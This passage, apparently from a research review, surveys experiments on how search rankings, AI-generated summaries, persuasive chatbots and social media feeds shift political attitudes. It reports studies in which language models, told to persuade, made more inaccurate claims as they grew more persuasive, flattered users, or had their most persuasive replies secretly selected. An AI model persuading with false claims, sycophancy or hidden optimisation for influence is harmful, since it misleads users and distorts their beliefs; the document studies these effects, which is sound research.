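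In testimony to the US Senate, Epstein (2023) puts more weight on trust. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer nearly always comes first, so people learn from daily use to believe the top result. In one experiment, Epstein's team weakened this habit by putting the answers to simple questions at random positions in the list, and politically biased rankings then had less influence. The two explanations are compatible, since trust may well be part of why people open the top pages.

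### Searching to check a claim

Searching online to check a doubtful news story, as schools, governments and social media companies often advise, can make misinformation seem more credible even if nobody has rigged the ranking. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles to establish which were false or misleading.

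In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points (19%) more likely to call a false article true. In the second, each person judged an article before and after searching, and the increase was 7.1 points. Of those who had first called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had first called a false article true changed it to false. The effect was about as large when people judged articles three to six months after publication (6.6 points) and when they judged articles about COVID-19 in June 2020 (6.7 points).

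In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. The effect was concentrated among people who got low-quality results. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the search results. Unreliable sites copy each other's stories, and most false stories are never fact-checked, so a search can return what looks like independent confirmation. However, the link between low-quality results and the effect is only a correlation, and people who got worse results may have differed in other ways.

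Other studies found that searching helps. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (2021) reports that online searches reduced false beliefs on average. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching, and the videos' average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic alone doesn't explain why these results differ from those of Aslett and colleagues, who also tested claims about COVID-19. A false news article with distinctive wording may be harder to check than a well-known false belief that many reliable sites have corrected.

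People often word a query around what they already suspect, which affects the results they get. Someone who believes in the memory supplement might search for its benefits, while a sceptic might search for evidence that it doesn't work, and each gets relevant results that support their own view. Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied this pattern in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. Price (2025), in *Journal Article*, reports that the project included 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Unlike in the search engine manipulation effect, the slant comes from the user's query, and the software returns results that match it.

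Prompting people to correct for their narrow searches did little, but they were more willing to revise their beliefs when the researchers' own search engine returned broader results than people had asked for. They rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant, according to Scientific American, so a company might be able to broaden its results without annoying users. In a 2026 trial with 261 people, Bink and colleagues tried coaching instead, giving some participants a chatbot that taught them how to evaluate sources. It did not significantly improve their answers to medical questions, partly because chatting left them less time to look at results.

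### From the laboratory to elections

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race:

margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × vote manipulation power

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the measure is 25%, the margin is 2%. The formula is sound if undecided voters would otherwise split evenly, since moving 19 in 100 from one candidate to the other turns a tie into 69 to 31, a gap of 38. Its weakness is in the inputs. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* points out that not every voter uses a search engine to research candidates, and that the calculation assumes an equally strong effect on every undecided voter.

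The effect also depends on how well people know the candidates. In the US online experiment, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 38.7% among people who hardly knew the candidates and by 19.3% among those who knew them better. If the Indian result of 3.6 points applied to the same 8% of the electorate, about 0.3% of all votes would change, which could still decide a very close race. That is no larger than the effect of Fox News, whose arrival in American towns shifted an estimated 0.4% to 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates, though Epstein and Robertson describe the effect they found as much larger.

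Participants also searched only once and answered the questions again immediately afterwards. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might fade within hours, but argue that a real manipulator would reach voters repeatedly for weeks. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), from Epstein's team, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts. During those weeks, however, voters would also hear from opponents, friends and journalists. Epstein and Li respond that a candidate can answer a hostile advertisement with another, but can't answer a ranking when one company dominates search. That is a good argument about the results page, but the candidate can still reach the same voters elsewhere.

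In the 2017 study, participants could not change the query on Kadoodle, and the researchers had picked the most one-sided pages they could find. Epstein and colleagues therefore call their results an "upper-bound" on the influence of a biased ranking over undecided voters. But they add that the real effect could be larger, because people who write their own queries may feel more in control and so be less on guard.

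Epstein has since made a much stronger claim, writing in ProMarket that Google has probably been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. The figure resembles the 2015 paper's estimate that nearly 25% of national elections end with a margin under 3%. But a close result shows only that a small shift in votes could have changed the outcome. Google's rankings would also have had to favour one candidate strongly enough, and among the right voters, to cause that shift, and an experiment on a mock search engine can't show whether they did.

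## Laboratory experiments with AI answers

Researchers vary the instructions or sources they give the model, because an AI answer has no list of results to reorder. Some have asked the model only to summarize, some have asked it to present only one side of a question, and others have told it to change people's minds. Opinions shifted in all of these cases, and generally shifted more when the instructions were more partisan.

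### Plain summaries

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Yale experiment on AI answers that nobody had designed to persuade. The researchers asked 1,912 people, sampled to resemble the US population, to read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some people read text from Wikipedia. Others read a summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, which was told simply to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions.

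Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default AI summary, 3.67 after the liberal one and 3.36 after the conservative one. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summary moved the average 0.10 toward the liberal end, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step.

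All the AI summaries were factually accurate, so the differences came from framing, meaning what a text emphasises and in what tone. An accurate account of a strike can dwell on the workers' grievances or on the disruption to the city. The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have clashed with the model's own lean. GPT-4o also tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even with a simpler instruction.

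The finding that the default summary had an average effect is fragile. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the summary had no significant effect on any group, and a further test gave moderate evidence of no effect in each. Using Wikipedia as the study's baseline also doesn't establish that Wikipedia is neutral. The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, quotes Karell as saying that they would probably have found no effect with the attacks of September 11, on which people already hold firm views.

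### A one-sided summary above balanced results

Most people see AI answers on a search page, alongside other sources. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) built such a page and showed it to 2,004 US adults in April 2025. The page covered raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. It listed 12 invented results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. For most participants, the page also included a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, either at the top or in the middle.

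The answer was one-sided because the researchers had told GPT-4o to stress only the benefits or only the harms. They hadn't told it to persuade, though, and it used only the 12 results. The summary added no evidence to the page, so it wouldn't have changed the attitude of a reader who calculated odds as in the ten-article example. Yet on a six-point scale, attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable with a benefit summary than with no summary, and 0.40 points less favourable with a harm summary. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so extra reading time doesn't explain the difference.

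The evidence is weaker for effects on what people planned to do and which laws they supported. Harm summaries moved both by about a third of a point in the expected direction. Benefit summaries moved plans by 0.15 points and policy support by 0.06, which could be chance. Position mattered less than it does for ordinary results. A harm summary moved attitudes about a quarter of a point further at the top than in the middle, but its position had no clear effect on plans or policy support.

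Participants couldn't click on anything, which probably made the summary more influential than it would be on a working page. But many users of real search pages don't click either.

### Slanted sources and flattery

An assistant can also give a slanted answer because the documents it retrieves are slanted. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) describes an experiment that built on the search engine manipulation effect and tested attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants received information for or against the system, in a neutral or highly flattering tone. The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before.

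The results on trust were less clear. In the voting experiment, people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the slanted information, but belief in the "machine heuristic", roughly the assumption that machines are more objective than people, made participants more susceptible. In Xu, Dash and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence. People who trust AI from experience may also know some of its faults, but neither experiment tested this.

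Flattery is a form of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) distinguish sycophancy from inventing facts. A sycophantic model can distort a person's picture of the world without saying anything false, by returning material that supports what the person already believes. Users may also be poor at noticing sycophancy. In a study described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants judged flattering chatbots to be unbiased and disagreeing ones to be highly biased.

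In 2024, Nikhil Sharma, Ziang Xiao and colleagues compared chatbots with conventional search to study selective exposure, the habit of seeking out information that agrees with one's views. The echo-chamber effect was stronger with the chatbot, according to Nordot, and Xiao explained that the answers reflected the leanings of whoever asked the question. Commercial chatbots have changed a great deal since then, but *AI Pandering* describes ChatGPT and Grok still adapting their answers to a user's politics. Designers can also counter this tendency. Leung and Urminsky encouraged searchers to revise their beliefs by showing them broader results, and the same approach worked in a chatbot.

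### Instructions to persuade

In the largest experiments, researchers instructed the models to change people's minds. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they ended 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

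Conversation itself accounted for part of this. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved participants by about three points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the conversations remained.

The researchers then compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Giving it information about the individual user, the method many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Instructing the model to rely on facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, more than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Telling it only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points.

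Another method worked much like a recommendation feed. At each turn the software generated at least 12 possible replies, a second model predicted how far each would move the user, and the software sent the one predicted to move the user most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two open Llama models achieved without it. The user would have seen an ordinary reply, with no sign that the software had chosen it from at least 12.

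*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* the same month, is the main evidence on choices between candidates. They ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* that the typical shift was a couple of points, which is not huge but well above what campaign advertisements usually achieve. Roughly a third of the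 effect lasted more than a month.

According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but knowing this was not enough to cancel the effect. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, such an open attempt is not manipulation, except where the model misled people with false claims.

A more specific warning may help. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans and GPT-4.1, found that the chatbot was less persuasive when participants had read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. But the researchers had picked economic topics on which the participants disagreed with most economists, so the warning may have kept some people from accepting a correction.

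### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also used software, validated against professional fact-checkers, to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. The software rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy was lower in many of the settings that persuaded people most. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

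Two versions of GPT-4o also differed, although they were about the same size. The March 2025 version shifted people's opinions about three points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's changes to the model's later training had made it more persuasive but less reliable, and a user would have had no easy way to tell.

When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings they had found, the estimated shift was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. In the average condition, conversations contained fewer than six checkable claims, and 16% were inaccurate.

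False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive, although this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that persuasion rose with the total number of claims, and the number of inaccurate ones made no further difference. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce many supporting facts runs out of good ones.

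In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that the models in Lin and colleagues' experiments gave less accurate facts when supporting right-wing positions. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### Newer models and expert opponents

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. The models included the older GPT-4o and newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Among the human persuaders were 56 elite debaters who had each researched the issues for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses. The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

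The AI was more persuasive than the human debaters largely because it wrote more, and faster. It produced about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

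Two results suggest that participants were not just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. In a separate experiment, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. Also, when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, some of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, though it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

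The table puts the immediate effects on attitudes on a common footing by dividing each shift by the length of its answer scale.

| Experiment | Model | Instruction | Shift as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Summarise the event | 2.5% |
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Summarise it from a liberal viewpoint | 5% |
| Xu, Dash and colleagues | GPT-4o | Stress only benefits or only harms | 7.5% to 8% |
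| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Average across conditions | Persuade | 9.4% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Most persuasive settings | Persuade | 15.9% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Persuade with facts and evidence | about 13% |

The comparison is rough because the baselines range from Wikipedia to an unrelated chat, and the debaters picked issues on which they expected to do well. The last row therefore doesn't prove that newer models are more persuasive. The topic matters as much as the instruction. A model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters by only 3.9% of the scale, about half the average shift from the one-sided summaries across four health topics.

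### How an answer can inform and slant at once

Other trials gave a much more reassuring result. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,858 UK residents to research climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. In the main trial, 1,147 people used either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model. They rated true and false statements about these topics before and after their research. Research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by about as much with a chatbot as with search. Chatbot users finished 6% to 10% sooner.

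The trial found no difference between chatbots and search in how much they helped people tell true statements from false ones, but it could have missed a fairly large one. Doing research improved this ability by 0.26 on the scale of the statistical analysis. The estimated difference between the two methods was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the range extends well beyond that.

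This doesn't contradict the persuasion experiments, because two people can score the same on a knowledge test and still form different opinions, depending on the balance of the facts they learned. Suppose two readers know none of the ten findings about the memory supplement. One reads an AI answer that reports three findings in favour and three against, and the other reads an answer that reports five in favour and one against. Each reader learns six true findings, so both would do equally well on a quiz about the ten. But if both start at 50% and each finding doubles or halves the odds, the first reader stays at 50% and the second reaches 16 to 1, or 94%.

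Something like this may have happened in the UK trial. Researching the four topics also moved people towards progressive views, by a similar amount whether they used chatbots or search. The facts on these topics may favour progressive positions, or the available sources may lean that way. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and the similar shift with both tools doesn't show that either is neutral.

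In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found no difference from its ordinary behaviour. This may still be compatible with the findings of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. The reported analysis compares belief in true and false statements without tracking which side that was, so opposite effects would tend to cancel out. The result suggests that these instructions did not leave people worse informed on average, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they moved opinions.

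### What the designs leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decided who would use an AI system and on what topic, so they could attribute changes in opinion to its answers. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own tools and write their own questions, and those who consult chatbots about politics may be more trusting or better informed than average. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people after the 2024 UK election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. Those who used chatbots for politics were split fairly evenly on whether doing so had influenced them.

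Paid participants also give a chatbot more attention than it might otherwise get. Conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) acknowledges that people's willingness to hold long political conversations may limit real-world effects. A short summary above search results has a smaller effect but takes far less effort to read, so it could influence many more people.

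Repeated use could make the effects larger or smaller than after a single session. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell argues that modest shifts could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. That is plausible if the answers keep leaning the same way and each comes before the effect of the last has worn off. But a second answer may add little because it mostly repeats the first, and people may learn to discount a tool that always takes one side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effects of repeated conversations among the questions still to be tested.

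The largest omission from these experiments is competing sources. Most participants heard from one AI system and then answered questions, with no opponent to challenge its claims. In an election, both campaigns could use equally persuasive chatbots, and their effects might partly cancel, but not if many people relied on a single assistant with a consistent lean, or if the company behind it decided which positions it would argue for. Comparing AI assistants with ordinary search is also becoming harder, because the search engines used as the alternative in the UK trials now often put an AI answer at the top of the page.

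## Field experiments on working feeds and search pages

Two large field experiments on social media feeds had results that seem to conflict. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. On X in 2023, moving people from a chronological feed to the ranked one made some of their political opinions more conservative. In both experiments, people used their own accounts and could hear opposing views elsewhere, which laboratory studies seldom allow. But the researchers had less control over what participants saw than they would have had in a laboratory.

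### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Academics led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan ran the 2020 experiment with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From late September to late December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, and the rest kept the usual ranked feed. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published.

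Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one made a large difference to what people saw. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the chronological feed on Facebook contained 15.2% more political content and 43% less uncivil content. It also contained 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, although such content made up only 2.6% of the average feed. Participants with a chronological feed spent 37% more time on the platforms each day than the average US user, compared with 73% more for those with a ranked feed.

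After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, issue positions or affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other). Guess and colleagues, quoted in Reason (2023), concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects".

Other experiments in the same project also found no effect on attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no detectable effect on eight measures, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

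One experiment removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. This cut the political news in their feeds by more than half, and they ended up knowing less about the news. Reshares had carried some untrustworthy content, but more from trustworthy sources. Changing a feed can affect what people know even when their political opinions stay the same.

### Meta's emergency changes

The US presidential election fell in the middle of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranked feed during the study to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the vote. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Random assignment still made the comparison fair, since both groups lived through the same weeks. But the chronological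 feed was compared with a ranked feed that was meant to show less untrustworthy news than usual, so the results may not apply to Facebook's normal ranked feed.

To estimate how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta data on views of links to more than a thousand news outlets. From election day until March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was about 41% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (the same gap as the 68.8% rise, but as a percentage of the chronological feed's share). If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, a normal ranked feed's share would have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's.

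This adjustment is crude, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the drop overlapped with only part of the experiment. It suggests the emergency changes could explain much, but not all, of the gap in untrustworthy content. It can't show how a normal ranked feed would have affected attitudes. That feed might have made people more hostile than the chronological one did, or the two might still not have differed.

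Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat insufficient because the comparison feed changed during the experiment. *Science*, which published the paper, said in an editorial that Meta's emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The journal also published a correction in December 2024, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, 2024).

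Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could adjust its feed to look better while researchers are studying it, though they don't show that Meta did this. Guess's team registered its plans in advance, as good practice requires, but platforms have no such practice for changes to their ranking. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

### How much can a null result rule out?

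Even without the emergency changes, the Meta experiments could not have shown whether social media has polarised the United States. Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, calculates that changing the ranking shifted affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move someone at the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Over 40 years, affective polarisation in the US grew by 1.1 standard deviations. But Cunningham argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the total effect of social media is likely to be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, because they lasted only weeks and did not change the feeds of participants' friends and families.

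Cunningham adds that the results are compatible with social media having caused all of the growth. That seems too strong on these figures, since 20 times 0.03 is 0.6, or about half of the growth. Cunningham still doubts that social media was the main cause. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and it has not risen in the same way in other countries.

Experiments on individual users also miss how ranking affects the people who write the posts. If angry posts get more replies and so rank higher, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrier ones, which then appear in the chronological feed too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this possibility in discussing the Meta study. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials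 suit outcomes that arise separately in each person, and are a poor way to establish what causes polarisation across a whole society. This is a fair objection to drawing broad conclusions from the Meta study, but it isn't evidence that the missing effects are large.

### Turning ranking on at X

The Meta experiment tested only what happened when people lost a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happened when people gained one. In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked For You feed and a chronological feed called Following, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help.

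The polling firm YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month. The researchers asked participants which feed they normally used, randomly assigned them to either feed for about seven weeks between July and September, and then surveyed them again. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed both surveys. About three quarters of them had started on the ranked feed, which was X's default.

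| Feed before the experiment | Feed during the experiment | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Unfavourable to Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed increased the priority they gave to Republican policy issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. This measure averages partial scores, so the increase doesn't mean that 4.7 people in 100 changed their minds. The share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable was 5.5 points higher, and the share with an unfavourable view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was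 7.4 points higher. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these by more than about a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

In the table, the people who never used the ranked feed differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. Seven weeks of ranking brought newcomers to the ranked feed roughly to the level of people who had used it all along. Some of this resemblance may be coincidence, since people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news.

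The estimated effect of switching on is based on only 1,206 people, about half of whom changed feeds, so the true effects could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities, from 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations and from 1.8 to 13.0 for Zelensky. Because one of several questions could show an effect by chance, the researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

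The finding that switching off had no effect is more reliable because it comes from a group three times as large. If switching off had as large an effect as switching on, it would very probably have shown up.

About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension check, 89% were on the right feed. The researchers compared people by the feed they were told to use, so those who ignored the instruction should make the effect look slightly smaller than it was. People who had to change feeds dropped out a little more often than the rest (22.7% against 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest that this does not explain the results.

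Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with, which agrees with the Meta study. People's opinions on an issue can change without affecting either of these, since someone may lose sympathy for Ukraine without liking Democrats any less. Most of the change in opinion seems to have been among Republicans and independents, with little among Democrats, though the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

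The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones even in the ranked feed, which moved people to the right. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the ranked one, and political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

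None of this shows that X intended to change anyone's politics. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement. He thinks the same method could favour other political views in another country. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has changed how it ranks posts since the experiment.

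### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. For example, a user might follow 20 accounts, none of them political. The ranked feed shows posts from other accounts, including those of conservative activists, and the user starts following five of the activists. If the user later returns to the chronological feed, activists make up a fifth of the accounts in it. Researchers who recruit this user only after those follows, and then turn ranking off, may well find no change in opinions, because the activists' posts still appear in the feed.

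The researchers found some evidence for this in the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological one, by 0.18 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32), but did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts. The researchers also captured their chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher. People who switched the ranked feed off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

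This could reconcile the X and Meta results. Most people in the Meta study had presumably used ranked feeds for years before 2020, so the study could only test the effect of switching the ranking off, and the X experiment found no effect from that either. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who leave a platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking, and that experiments in which people leave have found political effects. In one, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving it before the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

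I would be too quick, however, to treat the explanation as established.

No participant switched the ranked feed on and then off again, so the experiment did not directly test the sequence in the example. The increase in follows also looks small next to the changes in opinion. Switching the ranked feed on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by 3.7 points, or about ten people in a group of fewer than 300, while opinions on the Trump investigations and Zelensky moved by 5.5 and 7.4 points. Some people probably changed their minds because of posts they saw in the ranked feed, whether or not they followed the accounts that posted them. Opinions formed that way might also last after the posts have gone.

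Self-selection is another possible explanation. People on the chronological feed had opted out of X's default, and people who want more control might also react differently to unfamiliar posts. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics, but that doesn't rule out differences in personality.

The explanation may also not carry over to Facebook, where many connections are friends and relatives whom people would have added anyway. Testing this would require Facebook users who had never had a ranked feed, and there are probably few left.

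### Moving hostile posts up or down

A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so an experiment comparing the two can find no overall effect even when one of those differences has an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile political posts on X. *Science* published the study in 2025.

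They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed before it appeared. A language model scored every political post on eight factors, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

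After three days with the normal feed, the researchers altered the ranking for seven days. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a separate experiment, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, because the researchers could not access all the posts on X.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, but the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone because the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed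 no difference in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the change over those years lasted, and the researchers measured their effects only during the experiment and the day after it ended. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but only in short surveys inside the feed, not in the survey afterwards.

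Gauthier and colleagues' null result on affective polarisation is compatible with this. Their participants swapped one whole feed for another, which changed the mix of news, entertainment and activism, while Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain makes a similar point about the earlier experiments, that adjusting the political slant of what people see often has little effect, while targeting hostility has a measurable one. The expert also warns that the election campaign and participants' unusually political feeds may have made the effect larger than usual.

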